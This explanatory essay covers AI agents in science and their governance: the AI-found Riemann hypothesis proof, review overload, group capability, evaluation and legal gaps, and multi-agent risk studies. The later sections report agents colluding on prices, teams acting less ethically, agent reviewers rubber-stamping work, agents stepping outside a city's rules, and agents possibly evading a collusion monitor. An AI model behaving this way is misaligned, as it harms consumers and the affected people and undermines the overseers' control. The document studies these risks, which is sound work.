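On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. It determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given number. Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, as 175,187 files containing 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

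Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November, after dozens of people had compiled the files and several independent programs had checked the steps. Two tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the version of the hypothesis that experts had already examined, which Lean cannot check by itself.

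Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to 13 further statements and proves none of them outright. On 24 November, according to Torres, three mathematicians proposed a public project to coordinate the checking, produce a readable proof, sort out the related literature and study the new mathematics. Williams expects mathematicians to spend months drawing insights from the proof.

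AI is also making proofs easier to read. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Even the short edition is far longer than an ordinary paper, and readers who want to use its ideas elsewhere need to understand why the argument works.

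The same thing is happening with less famous results. Williams recounts that OpenAI released 706 of them at once in October. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help improve the company's write-ups, which can be hard to follow and can leave out citations.

### More work than people can review

Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that it would take them months to review what their agents produced in weeks. If four weeks of output takes four months to review, two people who ran their agents for a year and reviewed full-time would still have about three years of reviewing left. Publishing normally relies on authors to check their work before reviewers do. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that when authors cannot keep up with their own agents, nobody has checked the work before it reaches reviewers.

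Many scientists already have a milder version of this problem. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Someone who saves seven hours and spends two of them checking still gains five, but scientists with growing backlogs are having ideas faster than they can test them.

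ArXiv submissions reached a record 40,363 in September 2026, and the server responded to the increase by limiting each submitter to two new papers a month from 1 October. It attributed the increase partly to a small number of people who submitted very many papers. Contaldi's data do not support this explanation for mathematics, where submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. About two-thirds of that rise came from growth in the number of authors, which a limit per person hardly affects. Times Higher Education reported 42,152 submissions in October, with the limit in force.

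### Which limits organisation can remove

Groups of agents can reduce the number of experiments they need by choosing better ones. Suppose a laboratory tests possible drugs one at a time, each test takes three weeks, and one candidate in ten works. Finding one that works will take ten tests on average, or 30 weeks. Agents that suggest candidates a hundred times faster would not change this. A review panel that raised the success rate to one in five would cut the average to 15 weeks. If the laboratory could test ten candidates at once, it would have a 65% chance of finding one that works within three weeks at the lower success rate, and an 89% chance at the higher one. But each test would still take three weeks, and the laboratory cannot test candidates at the same time if the choice of each depends on the previous result.

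Some evidence suggests that agents can raise the success rate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two candidates, and Co-Scientist, a system in which several agents propose and criticise hypotheses, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's candidates blocked the scarring, while neither of Peltz's helped. Five drugs are too few to establish that the agents choose better.

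Agents also choose better when they learn from earlier tests. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026) reports that an agent that saw experimental results made 53.4% more discoveries than one that relied on its training alone. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) recommends a shared record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it. Such a record would let a whole group of agents learn this way. Zitnik notes that biomedical tests are slow and expensive and often give only part of the answer, so agents get much less feedback than they do in mathematics.

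Agents cannot confirm a hypothesis just by organising themselves, as Co-Scientist's best-known success shows. The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Co-Scientist suggested five explanations within two days and ranked the right one first. Penadés knew it was right because the laboratory had already done the experiments. A group without those results would have faced years of testing five plausible explanations, though starting with the right one could have saved much of that time.

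People with money and buildings have to provide any additional laboratory capacity. Google DeepMind proposes that public laboratories rent out bench space and instrument time to researchers who have predictions to test. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories. Robots can work at night and make fewer handling mistakes, but cells still take time to grow.

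Agents can relieve some of the pressure on human attention by checking one another's work, shortening proofs and drafting explanations. People also need a reason to do the remaining work. Mathematicians have traditionally earned credit for proving theorems, and *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving similar credit for new and compelling explanations. Universities and journals would have to make that change, and they tend to move slowly. However agents are organized, they can't understand a proof on a mathematician's behalf, but research can sometimes proceed without that understanding. For example, other agents can build on the Riemann hypothesis today because Lean has checked it.

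Gusev and Bernal Neira want institutions to decide now what they will do if agents become as reliable as expert reviewers, or if robots make experiments cheap. Either change could suddenly make organisation and individual capability matter more. In the 100-day project, cutting the slow part from ten days to one would bring the total down to 1.9 days. Making the agents twice as fast would then shorten the project by almost a quarter, compared with 4% before.

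## Overseeing a capability that belongs to a group

Companies test new models for dangerous abilities, and the law places duties on model providers, but most of these tests and duties concern a single model. The abilities of a group of agents also depend on how many there are and how they work together, and an operator can change both after the model has passed its tests.

### How a group can do what one agent cannot

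Suppose an agent solves a certain difficult step in 1% of its tries. An evaluator who gave it ten tries would see no success about 90% of the time, and might conclude that the step was beyond the model. But the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − 0.99^n

If an agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 63% for 100 tries and above 99.99% for 1,000. On average, ten of the 1,000 answers will be right. A group with a reliable checker, such as Lean for formal proofs, can find the right ones and discard the rest.

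The difference is far greater for a task with several steps. If a task needs ten such steps in a row, an agent that attempts it once has a 1 in 10^20 chance of finishing. A group that makes 1,000 tries at each step (10,000 in total) and checks the answers before going on will finish 99.96% of the time.

A poor checker removes most of this advantage. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

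0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99f)

If f is 0.1%, 91% of the accepted answers are right. If f is 1%, half are, and if f is 10%, 9% are. Adding agents doesn't change these percentages, because extra agents add right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion. With f at 1%, a group that picked one accepted answer at random at each of the ten steps would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

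The tries also have to be independent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that agents have a 1% chance on every problem of a certain kind, or that they have a 10% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the others. In the second case, 1,000 tries at each problem will almost always solve the one in ten but never the rest, so the group's overall success rate is only 10%.

Copies of one model probably fall between these cases, given the correlated errors that Kohli measured. Their choices can be very similar. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When it asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light.

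An evaluator can account for repeated tries by running a model 1,000 times and checking whether any run succeeds. But this doesn't measure whatever agents gain by dividing the work and sharing what they find.

### What the law and company policies measure

Under the EU AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose AI fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This test doesn't depend on how many copies of the model a company runs.

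Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its safety chapter applies to providers of these models "and not AI systems". A group of agents would normally count as a system, since it combines models with other software. But companies that follow the code must also consider the system around a model and the computation available to it, which is a good reason to test models in groups.

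Under European Commission guidance, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it poses systemic risk. The EU AI Act's criteria also include scalability, which could cover running many copies of a model. A regulator could therefore take groups of agents into account, but would have to work out how to measure what they can do.

Company policies have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its highest cybersecurity level, Critical, applies to "a model" that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write programs that exploit them.

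After the July 2026 incident, in which about 1,200 agents organised themselves, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached this level, at which OpenAI had promised to pause development. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing another version of the framework. The definition of the level leaves unclear whether an attack by hundreds of agents shows what one model can do. I think it should count, because an attacker who has the model can also run hundreds of copies. If it does count, the tests should also use hundreds of copies.

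The threshold for self-improvement covers groups better, but may do so too late. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a model can reach the Critical level either by becoming a superhuman research scientist, which is a test of an individual agent, or by making the development of new model generations about five times as fast for several months. A group could meet the second condition even if none of its members was a superhuman scientist, but OpenAI would find out only after the faster progress had happened.

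The same critique objects that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has passed the threshold and has not defined a generation of models. It proposes having an independent body measure METR's 50% time horizon, and halting when that horizon passes two months. This would be easier to verify, but METR's horizon describes a single agent and leaves out much of the work that groups do well. Measuring the speed of progress is also difficult. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated ran from 1.3 to 3 times, a range too wide to show whether a company has passed a threshold of 2 times.

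Some policies do take scale into account. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model one level below Critical in cybersecurity probably needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI can use it internally on a large scale. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. This figure measures how much the agents work, not what they achieve, but it shows that a company can collect data on a whole population of agents.

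Few companies publish tests of groups of AI agents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, looked for such tests in system cards, the reports that companies release with new models. In August 2026, the only examples were some basic tests in the card for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

A group's test results would also go out of date sooner than a model's. A released model keeps the same weights, but its operator can overnight double the number of agents or give them a new way to share results. Each change could require another test, much as a new model does.

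### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the group failures an evaluator needs to look for into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite having the same goal, as when Anthropic's agents wrote hundreds of changes to a game but nobody could merge them. Conflict arises from incompatible goals, as when agents told to rewrite the same program in different languages shut down each other's work. Collusion is cooperation that harms others.

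Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

- some agents know things that others don't
- the connections between agents spread errors or bad behaviour
- training or competition favours harmful habits
- agents react to one another in ways that make the whole system unstable
- agents cannot make promises that others can trust
- the group develops goals or abilities that no member has
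- attackers can exploit weaknesses that exist only in groups

This list helps an evaluator plan tests, but it doesn't include estimates of how likely each failure is. The remedies can also work against each other. Anderson points out that training agents to cooperate may prevent conflict but make collusion easier, while training them to resist manipulation may make them exploit others. Agents that hold firmly to their own tasks are harder for a group to lead astray, but they may be harder for people to correct.

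AI agents can collude with very little prompting. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

A single agent can also disrupt a group whose rules are vague. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), researchers asked agents to schedule a meeting and replaced one honest agent with one that kept making excuses. The group often postponed the meeting beyond the requested week, because nobody had said how many people had to attend or who could postpone it. Better models might have prevented these delays, but a rule about attendance might have done so too.

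### Teams that behave worse than one agent

A team of AI agents can behave less ethically than a single agent, even though its members can correct one another. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 12 tasks in which doing well for a business conflicted with behaving ethically, using the same model for both.

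In ten tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US agencies had accused companies of breaking the law, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team wrote a program. One program recommended news articles, and false articles attracted more readers. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

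The table shows the team's scores minus the single agent's, with each score on a scale from 0 to 1. In the consultancy, the ethics score measures how closely the work followed the published principles for Claude models. In the software tasks, it measures how well the work avoided false articles or missed sepsis cases.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
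|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better for the business than single agents and worse on ethics in all three settings. Single agents refused more of the consultancy tasks, which earned them high ethics scores, but this explains only about 22% of the ethics gap in that setting. Because language models had graded the proposals, Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of them. These raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72.

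The researchers read the transcripts and suggest two causes. An agent with a narrow task, such as projecting revenue, tended to consider only that task, whereas an agent working alone had to think about the whole proposal. Agents that raised ethical concerns often got no reply, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them. In the news task, one agent had written a fairly balanced program but approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible. Reviewers gave the appearance of oversight but mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work.

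The newer Opus 4.5 almost closed the ethics gap in two settings and left it unchanged in the third, so better training of individual models can help a group but doesn't always. In those two settings, the business advantage nearly disappeared too. Because the tasks trade profit against ethics, a team that pursues profit harder will usually score worse on ethics. The results therefore don't show that every gain in a group's capability makes it less ethical.

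The gap also varied between companies' models. It was large for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. All these models are now old. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, and the structure made little difference. The organisations differed mostly in who had which role and who could email whom, and none gave agents the power to stop the work over an ethical objection.

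### Enforced rules and written rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when rules do have that power. In their simulated market, two agents each ran a firm and repeatedly decided how much to make of two products. The price of each product fell as the firms made more of it. Both firms could earn more by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival. The firms could not send each other messages.

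The researchers compared three versions of the market. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion, and in the second, their instructions forbade it. In the third, a program monitored the public record of production for signs of collusion and could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn relief by competing again. The program applied penalties according to rules published in advance and recorded each one in a log that nobody could alter. They ran each version 90 times, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI alone and in pairs.

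| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion for every model and pair, while the written rules had mixed effects. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, collusion under the written rules fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

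Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding adds 100 in profit and the program detects it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least 400. The agents don't need to care about the rule, as long as breaking it costs them more than they gain.

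The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the existence of penalties alone did not make the agents obedient. Collusion might return if an operator stopped enforcing the rules after a quiet period.

The experiment may also overstate the improvement. The program looked for concentrated markets and specialised firms, and the researchers used the same two signs to measure collusion, so some agents may have learned to avoid the signs while colluding in another way. Lower profits would normally suggest more competition, but the fines reduced profits too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and that a market of two firms is very simple.

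Research is also harder to police than production. A program can measure how much a firm produced but often can't detect whether an agent ignored an inconvenient result. Enforcement should work best where a broken rule leaves evidence that a program can check, such as a proof with an unproved assumption, a paper whose numbers don't match its data, or a review filed after the reviewer had seen the others.

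### Distributional AGI safety

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider much larger groups, with agents from many companies. They argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills that buy one another's services, none of which is generally intelligent alone. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better way of assigning tasks. Nobody would have built the resulting system on purpose, so it would start working without having been tested.

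They suggest watching for tasks that a network routinely solves but no single member can, new collaborations that quickly produce new abilities, and small sets of agents that stay together and exchange a lot of information. Some of these signs are already common. In Anthropic's hidden-fact tests, for example, groups needed knowledge that no single member had. It is harder to say how wide a range of tasks a group must handle before its abilities become a concern.

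Their proposal has four layers of protection:

- **Market design** sets the rules under which agents trade, including limits on their access to the outside world, penalties for harm, and a verified owner for each agent.
- **Baseline safety** requires every agent to meet certain standards before it can take part.
- **Monitoring and oversight** look for dangerous changes in the group as a whole.
- **Regulation** covers liability, insurance, common standards and limits on how much power one group can acquire.

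Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the layers protect best if they fail in different cases. Correlated errors among current models are therefore a serious concern for any layer that relies on AI judges.

An agent that fills a database with repetitive text makes it harder for everyone else to find what they need, so Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee that rises with a new entry's similarity to existing ones. This would suit a shared research record, where it could discourage floods of minor papers. But it would also discourage replications, which are supposed to resemble the studies they repeat, unless the designers exempted them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that repetition is sometimes useful.

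Nobody has tested the whole proposal. The *Institutional AI* experiment supports one part of it, penalties for visible harm, in a very small market. Tomašev and colleagues identify several ways the proposal could fail. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Agents may send human reviewers more decisions than they can handle. The proposal also needs some central authority to run the market, and a company or a powerful group of agents could take it over.

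They still think a group might be easier to govern than a single AI of equal ability, because people can observe messages and payments between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model. This seems plausible if agents have to do business through channels that people can inspect. It is less convincing for a group whose members were trained so similarly that they make the same choices without communicating, as Anthropic's pricing agents did.

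### Human control over purposes and budgets

In Research City, people keep control of a few decisions and leave the rest to agents. The human governor, whom Asaria and colleagues call the mayor, writes the calls for proposals, chooses which laboratories to invite, sets up the review, and decides how much computation the city has. After a call opens, no person needs to do anything until results arrive.

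Agents could rewrite calls, invitations and review criteria, which are all text, but they could not give themselves more computation. Asaria and colleagues therefore consider the computation budget the natural point of human control. That control matters most if the mayor asks the city to design better researchers, judges or tools, because the agents would then be changing the institution that governs them. Asaria and colleagues have not run such a call.

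A budget limits how much a group does, but it is an imprecise way to limit what the group can do. In the example of an agent that succeeds in 1% of tries, cutting the number of tries from 1,000 to 500 would reduce the chance of at least one success only to 99.3%. Bringing it below 10% would mean stopping at ten tries. Better models and cheaper computation would also let the group achieve more each year on the same budget, so a mayor would have to keep lowering the budget to hold the group's abilities constant.

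The budget is more useful when the mayor also controls what it is spent on. A mayor can then refuse to fund a dangerous project before it starts, however little computation it needs. This works only if the agents describe the project honestly in their proposal and can't get computation elsewhere. Agents in Research City have already used a shared system that the city's rules did not cover.

### Do institutions make a group easier to follow?

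The clearest argument for institutions is that they can reduce how much people have to read. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Research City's laboratories submitted about 150 proposals, which the same person could read in a week at 15 minutes each. Proposals describe what agents intend to do rather than what they later do, but a person can use them to decide which projects to examine more closely.

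Records and roles also help people investigate afterwards. In MoltJournal, Törnberg keeps a public log of every decision. An investigator could find out which agent accepted a false paper, which model it ran on and which version of the rules applied. In an unorganised group, that information might be scattered across thousands of conversations.

One counterargument is that the same arrangements also make the group more capable. A good division of labour lets agents produce more work than anyone can review, and each agent may see too little of the project to notice a problem with its purpose. Törnberg accepts that an institution could raise scientific output while weakening accountability. A complete record doesn't solve this. Gusev and Bernal Neira have all of their agents' output and still ask how people can stay in control of research they cannot keep up with.

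Asaria and colleagues answer that a large population will organise itself anyway, so people should choose how. The July incident supports this view, but Moltbook's agents mostly ignored one another. Agents seem more likely to organise themselves when they have similar goals and a way to communicate. Most research groups have both, so their agents will probably organise themselves before long even if nobody designs institutions for them.

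The experiments suggest that some institutions help oversight much more than others. Shen and colleagues' teams had reviewers, but the reviewers were agents that deferred to their colleagues. The program in *Institutional AI* did not depend on the agents' agreement, and Lean and a fixed budget don't either. I would therefore give more weight to checks that agents cannot get around by persuasion than to job titles such as "reviewer" or "ethics officer".

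Researchers could test this by planting a harmful shortcut in a research task and giving matched groups of agents different institutions. They would measure how much sound research each group produced, how often it took the shortcut, and how long a human investigator needed to find out which agent had taken it and why. An institution that raised output but doubled the investigator's time would be a poor choice for dangerous subjects, though it might be fine for pure mathematics.

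### Who is responsible

When one company runs every agent in a group, it is reasonable to hold that company responsible for what the group does. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to company law, under which a firm can be liable for harm even if no single employee is to blame. They would also link every agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified owner.

Groups of agents with several operators are harder to oversee. On EinsteinArena, for example, agents from several operators produced the record arrangement of spheres. If agents had developed something dangerous in this way, each operator could truthfully say that its own agents had taken only one step.

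*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents a mathematical version of this problem. It assumes that nobody should bear responsibility for an outcome they did not help cause, or more responsibility than their knowledge of it justifies. Suppose three people contributed to an accident, and their knowledge justifies shares of at most 30%, 20% and 10%. These add up to 60%, so at least 40% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The paper proves that above a certain level of autonomy, a group of people and agents cannot divide up all the responsibility in a meaningful way while following both rules.

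People can still hold someone to account if they give up one of the theorem's conditions, as the law already does in some cases. Under strict liability, for example, a company that stores explosives can owe compensation for an accident it could not have foreseen. Legislators could treat operators of large research groups the same way. This would give operators a reason to keep good records and limit what their agents can do, but it could discourage small laboratories from taking part in shared projects.

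Insurance could reduce that burden. Tomašev and colleagues suggest premiums that depend on an agent's role and the risk of its work, so that a group searching for sphere packings would pay much less than one designing viruses. To set such premiums, insurers would need to know how often groups of agents cause harm under different rules. Companies could help by reporting incidents and testing groups as well as models.
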